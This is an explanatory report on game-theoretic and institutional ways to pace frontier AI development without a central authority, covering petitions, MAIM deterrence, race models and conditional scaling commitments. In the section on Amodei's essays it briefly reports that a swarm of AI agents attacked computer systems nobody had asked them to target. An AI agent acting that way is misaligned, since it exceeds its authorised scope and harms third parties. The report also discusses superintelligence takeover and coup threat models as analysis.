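# Coordination mechanisms for AI that avoid creating a central authority

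## The race problem and the meaning of "central authority"

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. Many of them are in a race, each speeding up because the others do, though all might prefer a slower pace. The most obvious remedy is a single body with power over every developer. Researchers and company staff have also proposed arrangements that spread power among several independent parties, each able to refuse, check or leave. Some of these rely on pledges that depend on what rivals do, and others on mutual inspection or shared vetoes over computing hardware.

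In the summer of 2026, leaders of several of these companies said publicly that progress might have to slow and that none of them could slow it alone. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down first. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development, whereas a pause stops it for a time.

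The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) put the total at 1,224 a day after publication and quoted a slightly earlier count by company: 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about 4 percent of the three workforces. The list is therefore better evidence about research leaders than about staff at large, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The letter also asked for less than some headlines implied. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They also did not settle who should build the tools. John Schulman, chief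 scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed with a comment that the labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. In the same essay, it offered to slow down if others verifiably did. The economist Li Gan (2026) illustrates the difference between slowing alone and slowing together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A common rule limiting the share of computing power that each lab spends on capability research would stretch that to 69 months. If one lab adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow only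 part of the way. The model's main inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a scenario, so the months are not a forecast, but even without those inputs it is plausible that a common limit would slow the race more than one lab's limit would.

By September the calls had become more specific. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, state lawmakers behind frontier safety laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab has as much reason to hurry as before.

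### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Reporters at Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the situation with the best-known model in game theory. Take two developers, A and B, who must each choose to pace or to race without knowing what the other will do. With the usual illustrative points, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also uses, the payoffs look like this (A's come first):

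| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters. Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The argument doesn't require the players to misunderstand or distrust each other, and Kuhn adds that each needs to know only its own payoffs.

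Suppose the other payoffs stay the same but racing alone is worth 2, because the lone racer may lose control of what it builds or provoke an attack.

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A now does best by pacing too. If B races, A still does best by racing. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. In each, neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists also call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's story, retold in Wikipedia's *Stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

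The remedy depends on which table is the right one. Say A thinks B will pace with probability *p*. In the assurance game, pacing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should pace once *p* is above one half. Anything that raises A's confidence past that point, such as an inspection, a public promise or a good record, is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3*p* at every value of *p*. The gain from racing also rises with A's confidence, from 1 when B is sure to race to 2 when B is sure to pace, so an inspection that proves B is pacing gives A a stronger incentive to race.

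So cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires something that changes the payoffs. A guaranteed penalty of 3 for racing against a rival who paces would reduce the payoff from 5 to 2, turning the first table into the second. The case for a central authority begins with the need for somebody to impose that penalty, although repeated play, in which each side can punish the other later, may partly serve the same purpose.

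Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is an assurance game. Racing is attractive if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the same assumption makes racing ruinous. Rivals would have reason to attack first, developers would have little time to learn to control the system, and a victory would put enormous power in few hands. They give joint restraint a payoff of 10, against 2 for a lone racer, 1 for joint racing and 0 for a lone pacer. With these payoffs, a state should pace whenever the chance that its rival will pace is above one ninth, which is why they think even quite imperfect verification could support an agreement. But this conclusion depends on the payoffs of 10 and 2, which are assumptions.

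The public statements don't settle which game applies either. Axios' summary was that everyone may be safer if all slow together and that whoever slows alone risks defeat, but both claims are true in both tables. The games differ in whether a developer would rather race alone than pace together, and the petition leaves that open.

In formal models, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that either race, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states see little harm in losing control, and especially if they are about equally advanced, racing is the only stable outcome. If they see very great harm in it, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, the result is either an assurance game or a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races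 to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and pacing are at middling risk, and only pacing is at high risk. The agreement between two quite different models is some reason to believe the pattern, though neither can establish where real developers fall on the scale.

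Decision-makers act on the danger they perceive, and they disagree about it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Someone who holds that view may well be playing the game in the first table, while a frightened lab scientist is playing the one in the second. A mechanism that offers only reassurance can work among parties who fear the technology more than they fear each other, but it would be unwise to assume that all of them do.

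### Compute

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these perform. Gan treats it as a frontier lab's main input. The same chips can be used to train stronger models, do safety research or serve customers, so a lab that wants to pace its development can move chips from the first use to the other two. For at least a decade, developers have improved their models largely by using more data and compute in training. A frontier training run now needs many thousands of specialised chips working together, because ordinary processors would take far too long. Few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the great majority of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest layers.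 Developers that would never open their laboratories to one another therefore depend on the same few suppliers. This makes compute a natural target for a shared limit, and equally for anyone who wants to control the whole field.

### Four tests of central authority

Mowshowitz noted that some opponents of the petition call any groundwork for a deal "international tyranny", whatever its contents. The worry is reasonable, but without a definition it applies to every agreement that has a secretariat. In this report, a central authority is a body that meets four tests: it decides for all parties, it can compel them, they cannot easily leave, and it can expand its own mandate.

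A world government would meet the first three almost by definition. The fourth depends on its constitution, though a government that interprets its own constitution and commands the only army would have wide latitude in how it uses its power.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states to check whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It makes one kind of judgement about many states, but it cannot force a state to do anything. Its inspectors report, and governments decide how to respond. States can also leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and stronger inspection rights need each state's consent. The agency therefore fails at least three of the tests for a central authority. It would look more like one if a bad report automatically cut off a country's supply of reactor fuel or, in the case of AI, chips.

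Technical standards bodies seem to fail all four tests. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the protocols that computers use to exchange data, and nobody is obliged to adopt them. But a company that ignores them cannot connect to anyone else, and a government can write a voluntary standard into law. Because compulsion can come from outside the body that drafts the rule, the tests must also cover whoever acts on its decisions.

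A central authority could also emerge if states refuse to coordinate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. Katzke and Futerman see the same danger inside the winning country, where the few people who controlled the system would find a coup much easier. Such a winner would meet all four tests without anyone having signed an agreement.

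### Two questions and three defectors

A mechanism meant to slow a race without a central authority must withstand defection and avoid drifting toward central control. Defection means breaking the agreement, leaving it or staying outside it to gain while others hold back. A mechanism that stops one of these three kinds of defection may do nothing about another.

A secret cheat signs an agreement and then breaks its rules out of sight. Anthropic thinks that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Katzke and Futerman are less worried, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Both could be right, because a satellite can find a data centre without showing what its chips are computing. Fudenberg and Koh add that the longer a firm can keep new capabilities internal before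 rivals observe them, the bigger the lead it can build and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

When a party withdraws openly, what matters is how far ahead it can get before the others respond, and detection does not help. If the others can resume racing quickly, the threat of doing so may be enough to keep a wavering party in.

Bessent's objection is about defectors that never joined, and so is the lopsided case in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a leader's restraint gives the laggard its chance. The number of essential members may be small, though. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote when he signed the petition that the United States and China seemed to be the only countries needed to begin with.

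The quickest way to stop each kind of defector gives somebody one of the powers in the four tests. Inspectors looking for a secret cheat will ask for more sites and more kinds of data, which expands their remit. The quickest way to stop a quitter is to ban withdrawal. An outsider has agreed to nothing, so if persuasion fails, only compulsion is left.

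## The argument that only a central authority can end a race

Some people who would rather not have a world authority think that a race leaves no alternative. Their argument has four steps:

1. The race is a prisoner's dilemma.
2. Without enforcement, developers will therefore defect from any agreement to slow down.
3. Enforcement requires a single body above all of them.
4. So only such a body can end the race.

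Thomas Hobbes made the classic case in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a common power to punish people who break their word, nobody can safely be the first to keep a promise, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He was writing about individuals, and thought that states could bear the lack of a ruler better than people could.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, and nothing reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. Some technologies would then tempt powerful actors into enormously harmful acts. Bostrom's example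 from AI is a leading developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to somebody who takes greater risks. He writes that effective global governance would make this kind of problem trivial to solve, because the governing institution could forbid the harmful act. Without it, states have failed at easier problems. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

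Bostrom's own claims are weaker than the four steps, though. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, while calling it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not judge whether stronger global governance would be good overall. He also warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. By "effective global governance" he means a reliable ability to coordinate, which might come from strong multilateral institutions as well as from a single dominant power. His argument therefore supports the need for enforcement more than the need for a single enforcer.

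### Repeated play

The claim that developers will defect without enforcement comes from a model in which they choose only once. Real developers choose repeatedly, and each can respond to a rival's racing today by racing tomorrow. Game theorists represent the weight a player gives to future payoffs with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, either because the player is impatient or because there may be no next round.

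Suppose A and B both follow a harsh but simple rule: pace until the other side races, then race for ever. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first table, T (racing alone) is 5, R (pacing together) is 3 and P (racing together) is 1. If A keeps pacing, it gets R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). If A races now, it gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when

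R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5. Two developers who value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore keep an agreement without a central authority. They may still fail to, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Carrying out the threat also hurts the side that does it, so after a while both would rather forgive, and a developer that expects forgiveness is less deterred from breaking the agreement.

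This calculation assumes that B notices the cheating at once. If A can race unseen for *k* rounds, it collects 5 points in each of them, and pacing is worthwhile only if δ*ᵏ* is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the agreement can withstand at most six rounds of hidden racing.

The calculation also assumes that B will still be able to punish A afterwards, which may not be true of AI. Let one round of cheating win the race for good with probability *w*, and let the prize be worth 100 when it arrives in the next round. If the attempt fails, both sides race for ever, which is worth 10 from the next round on. With δ = 0.9, A gets 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 by pacing. By cheating it gets

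5 + 0.9 × [100*w* + 10(1 − *w*)] = 14 + 81*w*.

Cheating is better once *w* exceeds 16/81, or about 0.2. Greater patience hardly raises this limit. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 100 equals 10 points a round forever, and if winning still yields 10 points a round as δ approaches 1, the limit rises only to about 0.22. A smaller prize raises the limit much more. If winning were worth 50, pacing would hold until *w* reached about 0.44. The points are illustrative, but the same thing would happen with any payoffs in which the prize is large compared with the gains from pacing together.

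There are reasons to expect both a large prize and a high *w* in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state that fully automated AI research might turn a lead of a few months into one its rivals could never close. δ also falls if developers expect the race to end soon. If they think there is an even chance that somebody will have won by the next round, δ can be at most 0.5 even for a perfectly patient player.

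But whether anyone could win for good is disputed. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One argument is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival reacted. Another is that a laggard who can steal the leader's models may never fall far behind. If these arguments are right, *w* is small and the ordinary repeated game is a fair guide. Nobody has a good way to measure *w*, and a government that believes it is high will act on that belief whether or not it is correct.

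### Treaties that enforce themselves

Even if developers need the threat of a penalty, that doesn't mean one body has to impose it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied environmental treaties that have no court or police to enforce them. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

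A simplified example shows why such treaties tend to be small. Suppose that 20 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and that each country's cut benefits every country by 4. No country cuts alone. If three cut together, each gets 12 at a cost of 10. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they stop and the leaver loses its gain of 2. Their threat to stop is credible because stopping is in their interest. With four members, each gains 6, but if one leaves, the other three still do better by continuing, and the leaver gets 12 without cutting. So the treaty shrinks to three members, even though each country would be 70 better off if all 20 took part than if none did. In Barrett's fuller model, too, a self-enforcing treaty can hold many countries when cooperation adds little, but only a few when it would add a great deal.

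This is a much bigger problem for the climate than for AI. If Dean Ball is right, an AI agreement needs only the United States and China at first. Small groups can also use trade to pressure outsiders. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and Barrett gives the restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's nearly universal membership. Below the level of states, the political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had policed their own shared fisheries and pastures for generations.

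The example does show that an agreement can enforce itself only if retaliation is in the interest of the party that retaliates. A developer that fears superintelligence enough to pause alone cannot credibly threaten to resume racing, so its rival can ignore the threat.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could also punish a defector through sabotage instead of resuming the race. In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed that rival states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. The three men called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's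 mutual assured destruction.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, a MAIM attack comes before the harm. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM therefore doesn't depend on a state's ability to retaliate after losing, or even on proof of who carried out the sabotage. They think the threat is feasible because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to hide underground, security at most labs is weak, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They also want states to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and eventually verify one another's compliance.

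Detection is the most obvious difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. A state might therefore miss a breakthrough, or it might mistake a rival's new cloud service for a sprint to superintelligence and attack it. Because each side knows that the other may attack on a suspicion, both have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would involve the same uncertainty, with or without MAIM, and that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence,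 which leaves time to respond. The first reply seems right, but it shows only that MAIM does not make the problem worse. The second depends on forecasts of something that has never happened.

A threat also needs a line that the other side can recognise. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise finds that the proposal falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought such lines hard to draw, because the more precise a threshold is, the less closely it tracks the danger it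 stands for. Delaney adds that a leading state could increase its computing power in small steps, so that its rival never has a clear moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But the automation of research, unlike an attack on a power grid, is a gradual process, and every frontier developer is already doing it.

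Deterring a race by threatening sabotage also risks escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat "unilateral and coercive". They also doubt that it would deter, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a state that is seeking total dominance. Even an undeterred racer, they say, would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. But that protection makes the remaining options more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only ballistic attacks would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja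 therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but a state that followed this advice would have to rely on its rivals' restraint to protect its most valuable technology.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, taking China as the state that feels threatened. China would have to expect the United States to disempower it with superintelligence, which Delaney estimates is about 70 percent likely. It would then have to respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage slows AI development that much. The inputs are one person's guesses, but the exercise shows how many things must go right for deterrence to replace an enforcer.

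MAIM avoids a single body that decides for everyone, but it keeps much of what people dislike about one. Each major power would judge for itself which foreign projects were too dangerous and could use force against them, and the targets could not opt out. Vague red lines would also let the list of forbidden projects grow. A smaller country that wants its own data centres may see little difference between being policed by two such powers and by one.

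Other proposals would make winning less decisive instead of threatening the winner. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States become resilient enough to withstand a rival's getting to AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In the repeated game, resilience reduces both the prize and *w*. Resilience needs no common authority, and a state can start building it alone.

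### How many racers, and what they know

The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma even if developers don't fear the technology more than they fear their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams that can give up safety for speed. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

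In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, maximal enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, both take half the possible precautions and each can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. This is effectively a prisoner's dilemma. If μ is 2, however, the same two teams take full precautions without any agreement.

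The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by cutting corners. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

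Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind will give up precautions to stay in front, whereas an ignorant team has no particular rival to worry about. Armstrong and colleagues found that the safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The ranking of the other two cases can change, since at low enmity and low μ it may be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

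Real developers publish test scores and sell access to their models, so they are nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top, except for whatever they keep internal. This complicates the case for openness between rivals, because checks that a lab has kept to a limit are useful to an agreement but may speed up the race if they also reveal how close the lab is to the leader. The model includes no agreements and its teams race only once, so it can't show which effect would be greater.

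Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, for example through shared technology or joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. Neither requires a central authority. If every team merged, however, the race would end with a single developer controlling the technology, which is close to what many people want to avoid.

### What survives of the argument

The remaining case for a central authority depends mostly on timing. If a short burst of hidden racing has a good chance of winning outright, the threat of a later response will not deter it, so someone has to detect the cheating and stop it before it succeeds. Hobbes' argument assumes that a sovereign can do this, but a world body that discovered a secret project only after it had succeeded would be as helpless as a rival state. The case for a single enforcer therefore depends on whether it would detect more cheating, or act sooner,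 than several independent parties could.

A central authority might act sooner, since it would not have to negotiate each response. Bostrom notes that holdouts can delay international agreements for decades, while the interval between a clear warning and disaster could be very short. A central authority would also have some advantage in dealing with outsiders, who benefit from a self-enforcing treaty without joining it. But if the outsider is a nuclear-armed state that will not stop, the authority would have to choose between letting it continue and risking a war, the same choice that state's rivals face now.

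## Conditional and reciprocal commitments

A developer that will not slow down alone can still make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act if specified others do the same. A unilateral promise holds whatever rivals do. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a safety measure if one of its models shows a specified dangerous ability, whether or not rivals do the same.

A conditional commitment places almost no burden on a developer until somebody accepts it. Developers can therefore offer one without fear of falling behind, but the offer is also weak evidence that they mean it.

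### Why two promises are not enough

Suppose developer A promises to pace if developer B paces, and B promises to pace if A does. Both keep their word if both pace, and also if both race, since neither condition is then met. A promise is broken only when one paces and the other races, and the one racing has broken it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, the two promises therefore rule out the payoffs of 5 and 0, which removes the temptation to race alone. But they don't ensure that developers who are already racing will move from 1 point each to 3 points each, because each can wait indefinitely for the other to pace without breaking its word.

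Two parties making conditional commitments need a shared start date so that neither has to go first, a trigger both would recognise, and a way to check each other. "We will slow down once others do" has none of these. Party A could instead promise to keep to a compute limit from 1 March if Party B has signed the same text by then, and for as long as inspectors find B under the same limit.

### Promises that can read each other

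Game theorists have worked out what conditional promises could achieve if each side could fully see and trust the other's promise. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pace. Otherwise, race." Both pace and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program races, and B gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, with no later punishment and no authority above them. They avoid the waiting problem because each program responds to the other's commitment, which it can read before either side moves, rather than to the other's action.

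The test for identical text is fragile, since a program that behaves the same way but has one extra space would fail it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will pace, and paces if it finds one. Given enough time to search, two such programs will both pace, whereas two people who each say "I will if you will" might both wait forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs pace". If there were a proof of X, each program would find it and pace, so X would be true. By the theorem, a proof of X exists, so both programs find it and pace.

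*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, proves a more general result. (Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable.) In a two-player game where each side may adopt or decline a conditional commitment, such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the first table, each player can guarantee itself 1. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain 3 points each, but also a deal in which a fair coin decides between joint pacing and letting A race alone, which gives A an average of 4 points and B only 1.5. B would still do better than in an open race, but it might well refuse in the hope of better terms. The theorem shows that a stable deal exists, but the two sides must still bargain over which one to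 adopt.

Both results assume that each side can read the other's full commitment and that the commitment is then carried out automatically. A company's published policy is not the procedure its leaders will use to make decisions, and the company can revise the policy later.

### Scaling policies and rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

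A developer can make an if-then commitment without trusting its rivals, but the commitment is hardest to keep when they are doing well, because a capability dangerous enough to trigger a pause is also one that competitors will be eager to have. In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

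Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went further, making what had been mainly an if-then commitment depend heavily on rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company was now willing to cross a threshold first, unless rivals had explicitly committed not to. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Time reported that Anthropic had promised to delay development if its leaders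 judged that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that a company whose promise depends on others should say so from the start. Doing so would give rivals a reason to sign up and let the company invoke the condition without losing trust. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who recalls more than a dozen times when its employees called the old policy binding. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, replies that companies know too little to choose hard commitments well and will sometimes regret them. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but thinks Anthropic should still face consequences for breaking it.

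They may both be right. Even if the revision was justified, it gives rivals and foreign governments reason to think Anthropic may rewrite a burdensome promise when the time comes to keep it. That makes the company's later offers harder to believe, including those its leaders intend to honour.

### The offer to pause

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did the same. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company proposed a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but gave few details. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai read the proposal as a collective pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time and verify one another's compliance. Anthropic planned to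 bring governments, scientists and competitors together to work out the terms. Until they agree on terms, the offer has no start date, list of necessary participants or agreed inspector, so every laboratory could endorse it without slowing down.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced that month, proposed something that Anthropic could do by itself. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. This rule would help prevent one company from pulling far ahead, but it would not reliably slow the field. A rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rival would then be under the same restriction, and a third laboratory could overtake it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, was therefore wrong to argue that the frontier would stand still "by definition".

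### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps. He gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during the summer a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added principles for legislation and another voluntary step. Most of the programme depends on other people:

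| Measure | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed in September and has begun | Nothing |
| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic adopted it in November, as an experiment | Nothing |
| The same wait, but for 60 to 90 days | Proposed | A law covering all frontier developers |
| Common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies | Proposed | Rivals, and government help with legal obstacles such as antitrust law |
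| Agreements with China and other authoritarian states | Proposed | Those governments, and a way to verify compliance |

On the day of the first essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and wrote that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The head of Google DeepMind also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for something close to reciprocity, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

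Altman's promise about evaluators was the only clear case of one company matching another's commitment. It was also the easiest commitment to match, because evaluators can monitor a race between companies without slowing it. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is only part of a conditional commitment, which also requires a company to promise to slow down if others do.

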